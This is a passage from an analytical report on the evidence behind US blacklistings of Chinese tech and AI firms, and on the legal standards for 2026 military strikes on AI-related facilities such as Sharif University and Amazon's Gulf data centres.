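The same announcements show that more detail was possible. *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the list, deals with an eleventh company separately. According to the law firm Thompson Hine, officials linked that company to Chinese lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, and explained that the technology would help China make advanced chips for military use. There was physical evidence in the case of Sophgo, a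 chip designer added to the list the same day. BusinessWorld reported that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo was found inside a Huawei AI processor. An engineer can check for the chip by taking a processor apart, but nobody outside the government could test the claim about Zhipu in a comparable way.

### Xiaomi and the Pentagon's list

The Defense Department keeps its own list of "Chinese military companies", and companies can challenge it under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress ordered the first version in 1998, but the department published no names until 2020. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the 1998 law also let the president use emergency economic powers against listed companies. In November 2020 President Trump used such powers to ban Americans from investing in them.

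| Company | Court rulings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi | March 2021 | Restrictions suspended; the Pentagon later gave up the listing |
| Hesai | July 2025, August 2026 | Upheld, then reversed on appeal; still listed |
| DJI | September 2025, August 2026 | Upheld, then partly reversed; still listed |
| WuXi AppTec | August 2026 | Listing suspended |
| Alibaba | October 2026 | One restriction suspended; still listed |

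The department put Xiaomi, best known for its smartphones, on the list in January 2021, in the last week of Trump's first term. When Xiaomi sued, the department had to show its reasons to a federal judge, Rudolph Contreras. The two main reasons were that Xiaomi was investing heavily in 5G mobile networks and AI, which the department connected with China's military modernisation, and that its founder, Lei Jun, had received a Chinese government award for his services to "socialism with Chinese characteristics".

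Contreras suspended the restrictions in March 2021. He noted that 5G and AI were fast becoming standard in consumer electronics, so investing in them did not tie a company to the army. More than 500 entrepreneurs had received the same award since 2004, among them the head of a company that made infant formula. He also read the law's phrase "affiliated with" to require effective control or common ownership, and found that the department had shown neither. He doubted the matter was urgent, because the department had not used its power for nearly two decades. In May the government agreed to drop the listing.

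No one has shown that either fact was wrong, but both were weak evidence because they were about as likely to be true of innocent companies. If nearly every large phone maker invests in AI, the investment has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change a reader's opinion. The award was only slightly stronger evidence. A judge could see how weak the evidence was only because Xiaomi sued. In January, investors who had to plan to sell their shares had only the company's name and the department's claim to go on.

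Congress has since made such cases easier for the government to win. The department compiles the current list under Section 1260H, a 2021 law. An amendment in December 2024 extended the list to companies "affiliated with" a range of Chinese military and state bodies. Congress defined affiliation as "close formal or informal association", a much looser standard than the control Contreras had required. The amendment also required the department to publish a justification for each company, and allowed it to show classified evidence to a judge without showing the company.

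### Hesai and DJI

In 2025 Judge Paul Friedman of the same Washington court upheld the listings of Hesai and DJI. Hesai makes lidar, a laser sensor that lets self-driving cars measure their surroundings, and DJI is the world's largest drone maker.

Hesai's case depended largely on the meaning of a legal term. Export Compliance Daily's *DC Court Upholds Hesai's Designation as Chinese Military Company* (2025) reports that Friedman first had to decide what Congress meant by a "military-civil fusion contributor", a company that helps China's defence industry while receiving certain kinds of state support. He accepted that Hesai was one. EVMagz, a trade site, names lidar's civilian and military uses and Hesai's cooperation with Chinese agencies as the main factors.

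The DJI ruling favoured the government more strongly, on weaker evidence. According to PetaPixel's *DJI Loses Its Lawsuit Against the Pentagon* (2025), Friedman did not fully accept the department's account of who owned DJI or how close it was to the Chinese state, but he let the listing stand because one valid ground was enough and because judges owe the department deference on national security. The section of the department's report headed "DJI Contributes to the Chinese Defense Industrial Base" was blacked out except for the heading. *Judge May Review Classified DOD Evidence In DJI Drone Case* (Foretek, 2025) reported that Friedman had said in July he might need to read the classified reasoning. He decided without it, using the department's legal briefs and other parts of its report.

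An appeals court rejected that approach on 14 August 2026. Judge Garcia (2026) wrote in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense* that courts must judge an agency by the reasons it actually relied on, and that nobody who had seen only the public record knew what those reasons were. The blacked-out explanation might have had nothing to do with the facts government lawyers later emphasised. Garcia sent the case back to the lower court, which may now read the classified report and decide whether DJI or its lawyers get some form of access to it.

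DJI lost on its other arguments, including one about the "National Enterprise Technology Center" status that China had granted it. The department's evidence was a news article reporting that China had recognised 1,636 such centres and that they received tax breaks and cash subsidies of up to 5 to 15 million yuan. DJI said it had never received any assistance through the status, but the court thought the department could reasonably infer that DJI had. The department had to meet only a low threshold, which was evidence that "a reasonable mind might accept".

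A subsidy shared by 1,636 centres is weak evidence of military work, even if it satisfies the law's test for state assistance. DJI claimed that Volkswagen, Nissan and Nokia Bell held the same status, but the court had no evidence on that. When the Pentagon wins such a case, the ruling shows that its conclusion was permissible. A loss is more informative, because the test is designed to be easy for the government to pass.

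Hesai won its appeal four days later on a different question, whether the company should have seen the evidence beforehand. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense* (2026), Garcia held that the department must show a company the unclassified material it plans to use, and let the company reply, before finalising a listing. Since 2001 the court had required the same for groups that the State Department wanted to designate as terrorist organisations.

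DJI had also complained that it got no warning, but it lost. It claimed that the listing had largely shut it out of its own trade, which was hard to believe because DJI was a market leader. Hesai instead pointed out that listed companies automatically lose the right to compete for certain government contracts, and the court agreed that the Constitution protects that right.

The department objected that a warned company could hide its ties to the Chinese state by selling assets or disguising its owners. That danger is sometimes real, and Garcia accepted that a specific risk could justify skipping the warning. But the department had not identified one, and Hesai was publicly traded and already knew it was under suspicion because the department had listed it once before.

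Hesai's victory was limited. The court left the listing in place while the department repeats the process, and the ruling covers only unclassified evidence. A company that faces a secret accusation can still be unable to answer it, even if a judge reads the file carefully. The judge can tell whether a document supports the department's conclusion, but is less likely to notice an error that the company might spot quickly, such as an informant confusing two companies with similar names.

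### DeepSeek and the Alibaba memo

Officials can also accuse a company through the press, without a committee vote or court review of the evidence. In June 2025 a senior State Department official, speaking anonymously, told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services and would probably continue to do so. The official also alleged that DeepSeek had tried to obtain restricted chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia.

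The government released no documents. The most concrete detail was that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in purchasing records of the Chinese military and its suppliers, a figure that Reuters could not verify independently. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters' questions. Nvidia, whose chips were at issue, said its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired chips.

Even if the figure is right, it proves less than the official claimed. DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download, so an army can order software built on them without the company's help or knowledge. Reuters later found about a dozen military tenders from 2025 that named DeepSeek, which supports the claim that the Chinese military wants to use the models. The serious part of the accusation, that DeepSeek's assistance went beyond open access, still rested only on the word of an anonymous official.

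The accusation against Alibaba that November reportedly rested on more intelligence. Alibaba runs online shops and sells cloud computing, and its Qwen models are among China's leading AI systems. The Financial Times described a White House memo that drew on declassified top-secret intelligence and alleged that Alibaba helped the Chinese military target the United States. The company had allegedly passed on customer data, including internet addresses and payment records, and its staff had allegedly told the military about undisclosed software flaws that hackers could exploit. The newspaper said it could not verify the claims.

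Alibaba called the accusations completely false and questioned the motives of whoever had leaked the memo. The Chinese embassy in Washington said the United States had reached its conclusion without valid evidence.

The word "declassified" may have made the claims sound better supported than they were. Readers could not tell from it whether officials had cleared the release of an intercepted message or only a one-sentence summary of it. The leaker gave the memo to a newspaper instead of publishing it, so readers also could not see how confident the analysts were.

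### The list of June 2026

The Pentagon posted its next list on 13 February 2026 and had it withdrawn about an hour later, without explanation. The June version named 188 entities, up from 134 in 2025 according to the Takshashila Institution's *An Updated 1260H List*. The new names included Alibaba, the robot maker Unitree, and the search company Baidu, which also develops AI models.

For one new name, a lawsuit quickly revealed what lay behind the published reason. WuXi AppTec does research and manufacturing for drug companies, so its case has nothing to do with AI, but the department used the same procedure. Its public justification was a single sentence that linked the company to China's state assets commission, its defence science agency and its army. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026) describes the internal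 report that the company first saw after suing:

| Published claim | Evidence in the internal report |
|---|---|
| Indirectly owned by the state assets commission | A state aviation group held 5.32% of the shares through a fund; reports of another investment |
| Indirectly affiliated with the defence science agency | Five studies, or sets of studies, with universities that the agency supervises |
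| Indirectly affiliated with the army | One study by a subsidiary with an army hospital |

Judge James Boasberg suspended the listing on 7 August, finding it probably unlawful. He found problems with all three grounds, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) summarises as "factually deficient". The ruling was preliminary, and the government may still win. Customers and suppliers had already begun cancelling contracts within weeks of the listing, and American customers had provided about 70% of the company's revenue in 2025.

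The dates are also a problem for the department. The internal report is dated 29 May, more than three months after the same justification briefly appeared in February. There may have been earlier drafts, but the department had settled on its conclusion by 7 October 2025, when the deputy defence secretary told Congress that WuXi and several other companies belonged on the list.

None of the WuXi evidence that the court describes seems to have required secret intelligence. Shareholdings and joint research leave public traces, and the department could have published them in June with little risk to any source. The public grounds for the AI companies are of the same kind. AP's *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (2026) reports that the department links Alibaba to the state assets commission and the industry ministry. Herald Business reports that the department also cited Baidu's ties to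 one or other of these bodies. Neither account mentions customer data, software flaws or targeting.

Among these companies, only DJI has a court record that openly shows the government relied on classified reasoning, in the redacted report behind its January 2025 listing. The June 2026 list included new public grounds for listing DJI, such as affiliation with the People's Armed Police, but Garcia thought it unclear whether the facts supported them. For Alibaba and Baidu, nobody outside the government can yet say whether secret intelligence contributed. The department has little reason to use any, because a listing legally depends on a company's owners, associations and subsidies, which an official can establish from company registers and news articles. The official does not have to show that the company ever built anything for an army.

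Alibaba sued in June. It said that it had no relationship with the assets commission, and that every company operating in China, including American ones, has to comply with the industry ministry, adding that "a regulator is not an affiliate." According to the Hindustan Times' *Alibaba sues the US, seeking removal from Pentagon's blacklist*, the company said it had given the department detailed evidence over several months and never received a reply. China responded to the list by imposing export controls on ten American companies in defence and rare earths mining, according to AFP's *Alibaba Sues Pentagon Over Blacklist Designation* (2026).

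Under American law, Pentagon contractors could lose business for sharing lobbyists with a company on the Pentagon's China blacklist. On 26 October a federal judge in California ordered the government not to apply that rule to Alibaba's lobbyists, according to Reuters' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*. Alibaba stays on the list for now. Fakti's *Alibaba wins legal battle against Pentagon* (2026) reports that the judge would not rule on the listing itself before examining the Pentagon's evidence for it.

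## What an attacker must show, and the 2026 attacks on AI facilities

Alibaba can ask a judge to examine the Pentagon's evidence while it is still in business, but the owner of a bombed data centre can ask only after the attack, and usually has no court to go to. An attacker's main obligations under international law therefore apply before the attack, and they come from two separate sets of rules.

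Two sets of rules apply to an attack on another state. The first governs whether the state may use force at all. The second, the law of armed conflict, governs what each side may attack once they are fighting. It binds the aggressor and the victim equally, so both may attack military targets and neither may bomb an ordinary school. A government that bombs a data centre therefore needs evidence that it was entitled to use force against the other state and that the data centre was a military target.

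### When a state may use force

The UN Charter prohibits force between states unless the Security Council authorises it or a state is defending itself against an armed attack. Some governments, including the American and British, hold that a state may also act against an attack that is imminent. Even on that view, training a powerful AI model is not an armed attack. A government that bombed a foreign AI laboratory in peacetime would have to show that the programme existed, that it was large, dangerous and military, and that an attack was imminent. Satellite images and records of chip sales can't show that an attack is imminent, though an intercepted order to attack might.

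Article 51 of the Charter requires states acting in self-defence to report immediately to the Security Council, and these reports tend to be short letters. On 7 October 2001, as the United States began bombing Afghanistan, its ambassador wrote that his government had "clear and compelling information" that al-Qaida had played a central role in the attacks of 11 September, but he included none of that information. Three days earlier, the British government had published a summary of the case against Osama bin Laden, with a warning that it was not meant to support a prosecution.

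A state that fails to report does not lose its right to defend itself. But in 1986 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, held in Nicaragua's case against the United States that the lack of a report may suggest the state did not believe it was acting in self-defence. The duty to report also applies to the use of force as a whole, so a government reporting on a war, such as the one against Iran that was justified partly on the grounds of its nuclear programme, does not have to list the buildings it bombed or explain why it chose them.

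Lawyers disagree about how strong the evidence for self-defence must be. Some would accept evidence that an attack by the other state is more likely than not. Others want "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard that no court has expressed as a number. The ICJ has asked for "fully conclusive" evidence for the gravest accusations. The analyst in the earlier example, who ended up 68% sure that a computing cluster served a weapons project, would meet the lowest of these standards but probably not the other two.

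The ICJ had a chance to settle the matter in the *Oil Platforms* case. In October 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a missile hit the Sea Isle City, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag. Three days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms in the Gulf. After a mine damaged an American warship in April 1988, American forces attacked more platforms. The United States reported both actions to the Security Council as self-defence, and Iran sued.

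In its 2003 judgment, the court placed the burden of proof on the United States. The United States offered satellite images of alleged Iranian missile sites, among other evidence, but the judges noted that it had no direct evidence of the type of missile that hit the tanker. Other mines found in the same waters had serial numbers that matched Iranian ones, and the judges called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive".

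The judges also asked why the United States had chosen these targets. American lawyers said that Iran used the platforms to watch shipping and direct attacks on it, which would make them comparable to a dual-use data centre today. The court was not convinced that the military activity on the first group of platforms was significant. It also observed that the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about mines and attacks on ships, but never about what the platforms were doing. The United States would probably have raised the matter if it had really thought the platforms dangerous.

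*Oil Platforms* was a limited victory for Iran. The court awarded no compensation because it found no breach of the trade treaty Iran had sued under. It did not explain how much evidence would have been enough, and Judge Rosalyn Higgins criticised the omission. The ruling came 16 years after the first attack.

### Having evidence and publishing it

The United States showed its evidence in *Oil Platforms* because Iran had taken it to court. A state must have good evidence before it uses force, but no settled rule requires it to publish that evidence outside a lawsuit. American and British officials have said the same about responses to cyberattacks, though the UN's experts have agreed that states should substantiate their accusations about such attacks.

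In *Evidence of Terror* (2002), written after the attacks of 11 September, the American law professor Mary Ellen O'Connell proposed a stricter standard for using force in self-defence, that of clear and convincing evidence. She also wants governments to present that evidence openly. If a government only has to satisfy itself, other states cannot distinguish self-defence from aggression, because an aggressor will also claim to have secret proof.

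The usual objections to publishing are that it could expose sources and that a state facing an imminent attack has no time for a public hearing. Both are weaker once the state has struck. Article 51 already assumes that the report comes afterwards, and bombing a laboratory may end the usefulness of an informant or a listening device inside it. A government could then often publish within weeks what it had to keep secret before the strike, though it would still have to protect a source who moved to another site or a method it also uses elsewhere.

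A more serious objection is that states do not act as if they had such a duty. Customary law comes from practices that states follow because they believe the law requires them, but governments have often used force while publishing little evidence, and their allies seldom complain. O'Connell's argument is therefore stronger as a proposal for a disclosure norm than as a description of existing law.

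Publishing intelligence would not be enough. Colin Powell gave the Security Council a long, detailed presentation on Iraq in 2003, which would have met a standard that only required him to present evidence. A public standard is useful if outsiders can test what the government shows and ask about what it leaves out.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

Once a war has begun, deliberately attacking a building is illegal unless it is a military objective. According to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, the building must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building that fails either condition is civilian. The definition comes from a 1977 treaty that Iran, Israel and the United States have not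 joined, but it binds them as customary law.

For a data centre, the important words are "use", meaning what it does now, and "purpose", meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. The building itself has to serve the army, so a contract between its owner and an army is not enough. A data centre would qualify if it stored military intelligence or ran a targeting model, but not if it only held the personnel files of park rangers, even if the rangers' employer were part of the army.

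Past use does not count either. If an army trained a language model in a data centre last year and now runs it somewhere else, the data centre is no longer a lawful target on that ground. The evidence an attacker can collect about AI work often concerns training that has already finished, so the attacker would need some sign that the army was still using the building or planned to use it again.

The prevailing view, according to Just Security, is that an attacker who is unsure whether a building is civilian must treat it as civilian. Under the US military's law of war manual, commanders must presume that an object is protected unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The Pentagon added that presumption in 2023, having previously denied that customary law contained one. The 1977 treaty specifically mentions schools, houses and places of worship.

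The presumption can be overcome without certainty. The acceptable level of doubt depends on the value of the target, the chance that the attack will work, and how many civilians would suffer if the attacker were wrong. A commander who knew only that a cluster was large and had military guards, which brought the analyst's estimate to 17%, could not lawfully attack it. The internal document brought the estimate to 68%, and at that level lawyers could disagree about whether an attack would be lawful.

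Many data centres serve both an army and civilians. Once an attacker establishes the military use, the whole building becomes a military objective, but the attacker must still weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain. The United States and Israel do not count damage to civilian parts of the same building as part of that harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross does, so in its view an attacker would have to consider the servers of banks and hospitals and ask whether a cyberattack could disable only the military ones. So for the American and Israeli armed forces, evidence of a single important military customer can settle most of the legal question about a data centre.

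These rules concern what the commander knew and do not require him to publish it, so an attacker who publishes nothing may have had excellent evidence or none.

### What hit Sharif University

In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) wrote that a direct American-Israeli airstrike had hit the university's Information and Communication Technology Center early on 6 April. The strike destroyed servers and research data accumulated over decades. He asked other universities to condemn the attack but did not mention artificial intelligence.

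The description of the building as the base of Iran's national AI platform comes from Iranian media. Anews' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026) credits it to Fars, a news agency affiliated with the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader. That report puts the strike on Sunday evening, but it gets the university president's name wrong, so his own letter is the better source for the time. Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*, citing another Iranian agency, adds that the government unveiled the platform in early 2025 and that the data centre was its main hub.

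When reporters visited the ruins the following day, the president, Masoud Tajrishi, said the centre served hundreds of companies and that the enemy had bombed it to keep Iran from achieving AI technology, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. He was guessing at the motive. The accounts are compatible, since a university's main server hall could well have hosted its email, its Persian language models and part of a national platform, but they do not show which of these the attacker cared about.

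Others confirmed that something had hit the campus. Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran's Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes a professor who told visiting reporters that all the university's web services were down and called Sharif "a purely academic institution". Al Jazeera's *ضربة في قلب جامعة شريف بطهران* (2026) compared satellite images from 6 March and 12 June and found clear damage to one building. The university puts its war losses at about $53 million. Iran's first vice president claimed the weapon was a bunker-buster bomb, but none of these reports confirms this.

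The data centre may not have been the only target. State media reported damage to the campus mosque and laboratories. In the opinion piece *As Iran shows, dual-use research risks making campuses military targets*, Ramezani (2026) writes that the strikes also destroyed the Shahid Rezaei Research Institute, which the United States had sanctioned over alleged work on drones, but he gives no source for this. If he is right, it would fit the student newsletter's claim about drone research on the campus, and the attacker may have had a stronger case against the institute than against the server hall. But evidence against the institute would not justify bombing the server hall unless the drone researchers were running their work on the university's servers.

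### Did anyone give a reason?

Neither the United States nor Israel claimed the strike at the time, and Al Jazeera wrote on 7 April that neither had given an official reason for attacking Iran's main universities. No specific official explanation for the strike on Sharif seems to have appeared since.

Two news reports seem to contradict this. Business Today's *Why Iran's Elite Sharif University of Technology got bombed* (2026) attributes a motive to "reports citing Israeli officials", who supposedly believed the targets were connected to military research, but it names neither the reports nor the officials. It also mentions reports that AI infrastructure "may have been" the intended target, again without identifying them, and adds that Israel had released no detailed evidence. Because these claims can't be traced any further, they are a rumour about Israel's explanation.

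The other is a CNN article from August, *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (Goldman, 2026). Goldman states that the United States attacked an Iranian data centre in response to Iran's attacks on its neighbours' data centres. He names no site and no official, so his statement is not evidence of an American admission. If he means Sharif, he attributes the strike to a government that had not claimed it and gives a motive, retaliation, that neither government had given.

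US Representative Yassamin Ansari asked, "Why are we bombing a university in a city of 10 million people?" (Common Dreams, 2026). Her "we" assumed that the United States was responsible. When two allies bomb the same city and neither claims a strike, the public does not know which government to ask for evidence.

Fars accused Ali Sharifi Zarchi, a dissident who used to teach at Sharif, of leaking the coordinates the attackers used to find the building. He replied that the centre was marked on Google Maps. The attackers needed no secret source to locate it, and they could have named their target without exposing one. But if a source had told them what the servers were doing, publishing that information could have exposed the source.

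The public evidence does not show that the strike met the test for a military objective. The strike may still have been lawful, because the attacker may have had secret evidence that the centre was in military use at the time. Sanctions on the university, the hope of slowing Iranian AI research, and Israel's general statement about military infrastructure in academic institutions would not meet the test, because none of them shows that this centre was contributing to military action in April 2026.

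### Universities that Israel did explain

Israel gave much more specific reasons for striking two other universities in Tehran. On 30 March its military said it had repeatedly struck Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the IRGC. Arab News' *Israeli army says struck Tehran university run by Iran Guards* (2026) lists the targets the military named: wind tunnels beneath the university, a chemistry centre and an engineering centre, all supposedly for developing weapons. Ramezani reports that the statement described the campus as "a civilian cover".

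The second was Malek Ashtar University of Technology. According to Kurdistan24's *Israeli Forces Strike Tehran University Facility Linked to Missile and Nuclear Programs*, the Israeli military called it a Defence Ministry institution that produced components for nuclear weapons and other military systems, and noted that it had long been on international sanctions lists. The New York Times report in The Boston Globe had counted only one university attack that Israel acknowledged. It described the target as buildings for research on missiles and chemical weapons, which fits Imam Hossein University better than Malek Ashtar.

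| University | Run by | What Israel said about the target | Support offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imam Hossein | IRGC | Wind tunnels, chemistry and engineering centres for weapons | Names of the facilities |
| Malek Ashtar | Defence Ministry | Nuclear and missile components | Past sanctions |
| Sharif | Civilian university | Nothing specific; a general claim about academic institutions | None |

Israel did not prove its claims about Imam Hossein or Malek Ashtar, since engineers use wind tunnels to test cars and bridges as well as missiles, and a sanctions list repeats an earlier accusation. But the claims are specific enough to check. An inspector with access to Imam Hossein could look for a wind tunnel and find out what models it held. Anyone can check who runs these universities, and a weapons laboratory is more likely at an IRGC academy than at a civilian institution.

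Sharif received less explanation than the other two, although it needed more because its military role was less obvious. Israel may explain a strike when the explanation is easy. If that is its practice, its silence about Sharif is mild evidence that the case was weak or that Israel could not state it without exposing a source. The United States, rather than Israel, may also have carried out the strike.

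Israel explained only a few of its targets. Iran's science ministry had counted at least 30 universities attacked by April, while a British scholarly association counted 16 damaged universities and research centres, according to Hearst. Press TV's *US-Israeli attacks damage 44 Iranian scientific centers* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster, reported a total of 44 in July, but for the broader category of scientific and higher education centres.

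*Universities are not military targets* (Qaiumzadeh and Gordafarid, 2026) argues that a government claiming military use of a campus must provide "clear, specific and independently verifiable evidence". The paper is right that dual-use research is too common to justify an attack. The American military also pays for basic research at many universities. But the paper overstates universities' protection by saying they lose it only if they directly participate in military operations. That is close to the test for attacking individual civilians. A building can become a target by making a less direct contribution, and a laboratory that develops missiles for a country at war would probably be a lawful target. The demand for verifiable evidence also goes beyond existing law, although it would make the presumption of civilian status much easier to enforce.

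### The attacks on Amazon, March 2026

Iran gave reasons for attacking Amazon's data centres, but the reasons changed and it supported none of them with evidence of military use.

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began their attack on Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Both belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to companies and governments. A third AWS centre, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* attributes that damage to debris from a nearby strike. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that, according to the company, drones "directly struck" the two buildings in the UAE, while in Bahrain one landed close by.

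According to Just Security, Iranian state television said the IRGC attacked the centres "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, traces the same words to a Fars post on Telegram, where they referred only to Bahrain. If that post is the original source, Iran claimed to have deliberately targeted the Bahrain centre, which its drone seems to have missed, and the quoted reason did not apply to the two centres its drones hit.

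The stated aim would be unlawful even if the drone had been accurate. An attacker must identify a building's military role before attacking, and an attack meant to discover that role treats doubt as a reason to fire. Just Security also says it is unclear how an explosion could reveal the building's role. Iran might have watched to see which American systems failed, but nothing public suggests that it did.

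More plausibly, Iran suspected that American forces used the centres. It had some grounds for this suspicion. Amazon is one of four companies sharing a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion. Several news organisations also reported that the American military was using Anthropic's AI model Claude, which runs on Amazon's cloud, for intelligence assessments and target identification during the war.

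But those facts concern Amazon as a company, and they would still be true if the centres in the UAE and Bahrain had only civilian customers, so their likelihood ratio for any one building is not much above 1. American rules also make some military uses less likely, because contractors must normally keep the Pentagon's data in the United States or on Pentagon premises. The lawyers at Just Security thought American forces would be more likely to run AI models in the Gulf, where being closer reduces delays, than to store data there. They found no public information that any army had done either in these buildings. Kahn reports that AWS declined to comment on Iran's claim.

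The building's civilian use was clear at once, because people in the UAE lost access to banking, payment and delivery apps. Under the law of armed conflict, this kind of inconvenience counts as civilian harm only if it leads to something physical, such as hunger or a failure of medical care. Destroyed civilian servers do count if the building was not a military objective. If Iran was not reasonably sure that the building was a military objective, the attack was unlawful regardless of the scale of the disruption.

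Iran also had to justify using force against the UAE and Bahrain at all. It could claim self-defence against the United States and Israel, but to justify strikes on Gulf territory it would need to show either that the Gulf states had attacked it or taken part in an attack, for instance by lending their bases, or that it could lawfully pursue American forces there. Iran had benefited in *Oil Platforms* when the court required the state using force to prove its justification.

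### The "digital eye", July 2026

The IRGC claimed another attack on Amazon in Bahrain in April. Ynet's *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks* reports that the stated reason this time was retaliation for assassinations. Retaliation does not make a civilian building a military objective, and an attacker whose target is a military objective does not need to justify the attack as retaliation.

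On 21 July the IRGC announced that it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, reported that nobody could independently verify the claim at the time. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) describes the claimed strike as another act of retaliation, for an attack on Darkhovin, the site of an Iranian nuclear power project. According to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026), the IRGC also called the facility the "digital eye" of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East.

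| Claimed attack on Amazon in Bahrain | Reason Iran gave |
|---|---|
| 1 March | To identify the centre's military role |
| April | Retaliation for assassinations |
| 21 July | Retaliation for Darkhovin; "digital eye" of US Central Command |

The law requires a current military use, and the phrase "digital eye" is at least an allegation of one. It could mean that the centre processed pictures from drones, which would make a strong case for targeting it, or only that Central Command bought services from Amazon. The IRGC published no intercepted message, network record or document that would help readers tell which. One specialist quoted by The New Arab accepted the connection because Central Command depends heavily on commercial cloud services, but that general dependence doesn't show that it used this particular building in Bahrain.

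There is a further problem with the claim. AWS's Bahrain operation was already offline, and the company had last updated the public on 30 April, according to TechSpot. A centre that has been out of service for months is unlikely to be anybody's eye. American forces could have been using surviving equipment that AWS did not mention, but Iran would have needed evidence of that in July. Its suspicions from March were not enough, because the military advantage has to exist at the time of the attack. (The date has caused confusion of its own. Goldman refers to "an initial April 30 attack" on the centre, although AWS had reported damage there at the beginning of March.)

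Outsiders eventually confirmed the physical damage. The IRGC released sharp satellite images of two damaged sites, in the towns of Askar and Zallaq, through the news agency Tasnim. OODAloop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show* summarises how Bloomberg checked them against free, publicly available images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites. Those coarser images also showed damage at both sites, but not how much. Clubic's *D'après les images satellite, l’Iran a bien détruit les data centers d’Amazon* adds dates from ACLED, an organisation that records armed conflicts: 18 and 21 July at Askar, and 22 and 24 July at Zallaq. The IRGC's account had mentioned only Amazon, but the building at Askar belonged to Batelco, a Bahraini telecommunications company that housed AWS equipment there.

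Bloomberg had to use the coarser images because Planet Labs was still limiting its pictures of the region, as was another American company, Vantor. The restriction made it harder to independently check a claim by Iran, which had sharper images and chose which ones to publish.

These pictures show whether the missiles hit, but no image of a damaged roof can support or refute what an IRGC spokesman told Tasnim, that the target was a major information-processing asset of the enemy. Clubic reports that Amazon, the Pentagon, Central Command and Bahrain's government, which could refute the claim, all declined to comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a military would not want to confirm that it used the centre, or to tell Iran where else it kept its data.

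The law requires a judgement about each data centre, so Goldman's statement that Iran "can legitimately claim" that data centres are military targets is wrong as a general claim. Iran named particular targets rather than making that general claim. It published a list of 29 regional technology sites that it planned to attack, and according to The New Arab it designated 18 American technology companies as legitimate targets. A company cannot be a military objective, though some of its buildings may be, and the attacker needs evidence about each one. This is difficult in practice because, as Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told CNN, data centres "don't carry a sticker" to announce that they hold military data.

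### Who could have investigated

No international body had a mandate to establish what the computers at Sharif or in the Gulf had been used for. The IAEA inspects nuclear material and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemicals, but neither has authority over data centres.

Several general institutions could have examined the attacks, but each faced an obstacle. The Security Council can order an investigation, but the United States can veto it. The ICJ needs the consent of both states. Iran was able to sue the United States over the oil platforms under their 1955 friendship treaty, but the United States announced its withdrawal from that treaty in 2018. The International Criminal Court has no automatic jurisdiction here, because Iran, Israel, the United States, the UAE and Bahrain are not members. The standing commission set up under the 1977 treaty to investigate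 violations of the law of armed conflict would also need the consent of the states involved.

The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran came closest in the case of Sharif. The council created it in 2022, after the government's crackdown on protests, to investigate human rights violations in Iran. Iran has refused to let the mission in, but it can collect testimony and images from abroad and might establish from them what the bombs destroyed. It has no right to see American or Israeli targeting files, so it would have to guess what the attacker knew.

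An investigator would also have arrived after the bombing, which may have destroyed the best evidence. Inspectors can still take soil samples at a bombed chemical plant, but the best evidence of what a data centre's machines were doing is on the machines themselves. Some evidence may survive in a cloud company's billing records or its customers' files. Amazon could probably establish quickly whether any military customer was using its Bahrain centre on 21 July, but nobody has the authority to demand those records on behalf of both sides.

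## How inspection bodies receive and test national intelligence

A government that suspects another state of running a secret uranium workshop can take its evidence to the IAEA. The agency may then question the accused state, ask to send inspectors and collect samples, all without publishing the evidence. Governments have no equivalent body to approach about a suspicious data centre.

### From a tip to the Security Council

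Under the IAEA's founding statute, member states should give it any information they think would help. Its power to act on a tip comes mainly from safeguards agreements, which are required of every party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty except the five recognised nuclear powers. A state with such an agreement declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none of it goes into weapons. The agreement also covers material the state should have declared but didn't, so a tip about a hidden workshop falls within it.

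The IAEA concentrated on declared sites until 1991, when it learned that Iraq had hidden a large weapons programme from its inspectors. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) describes how the agency then began to search for secret work and to rely more on outside information. Most of that information is public, but some is secret. *ESARDA contributions to IAEA's State Level Concept*, a paper by European safeguards researchers, still ranks states' declarations and IAEA inspections as the main sources, with outside information as a supplement.

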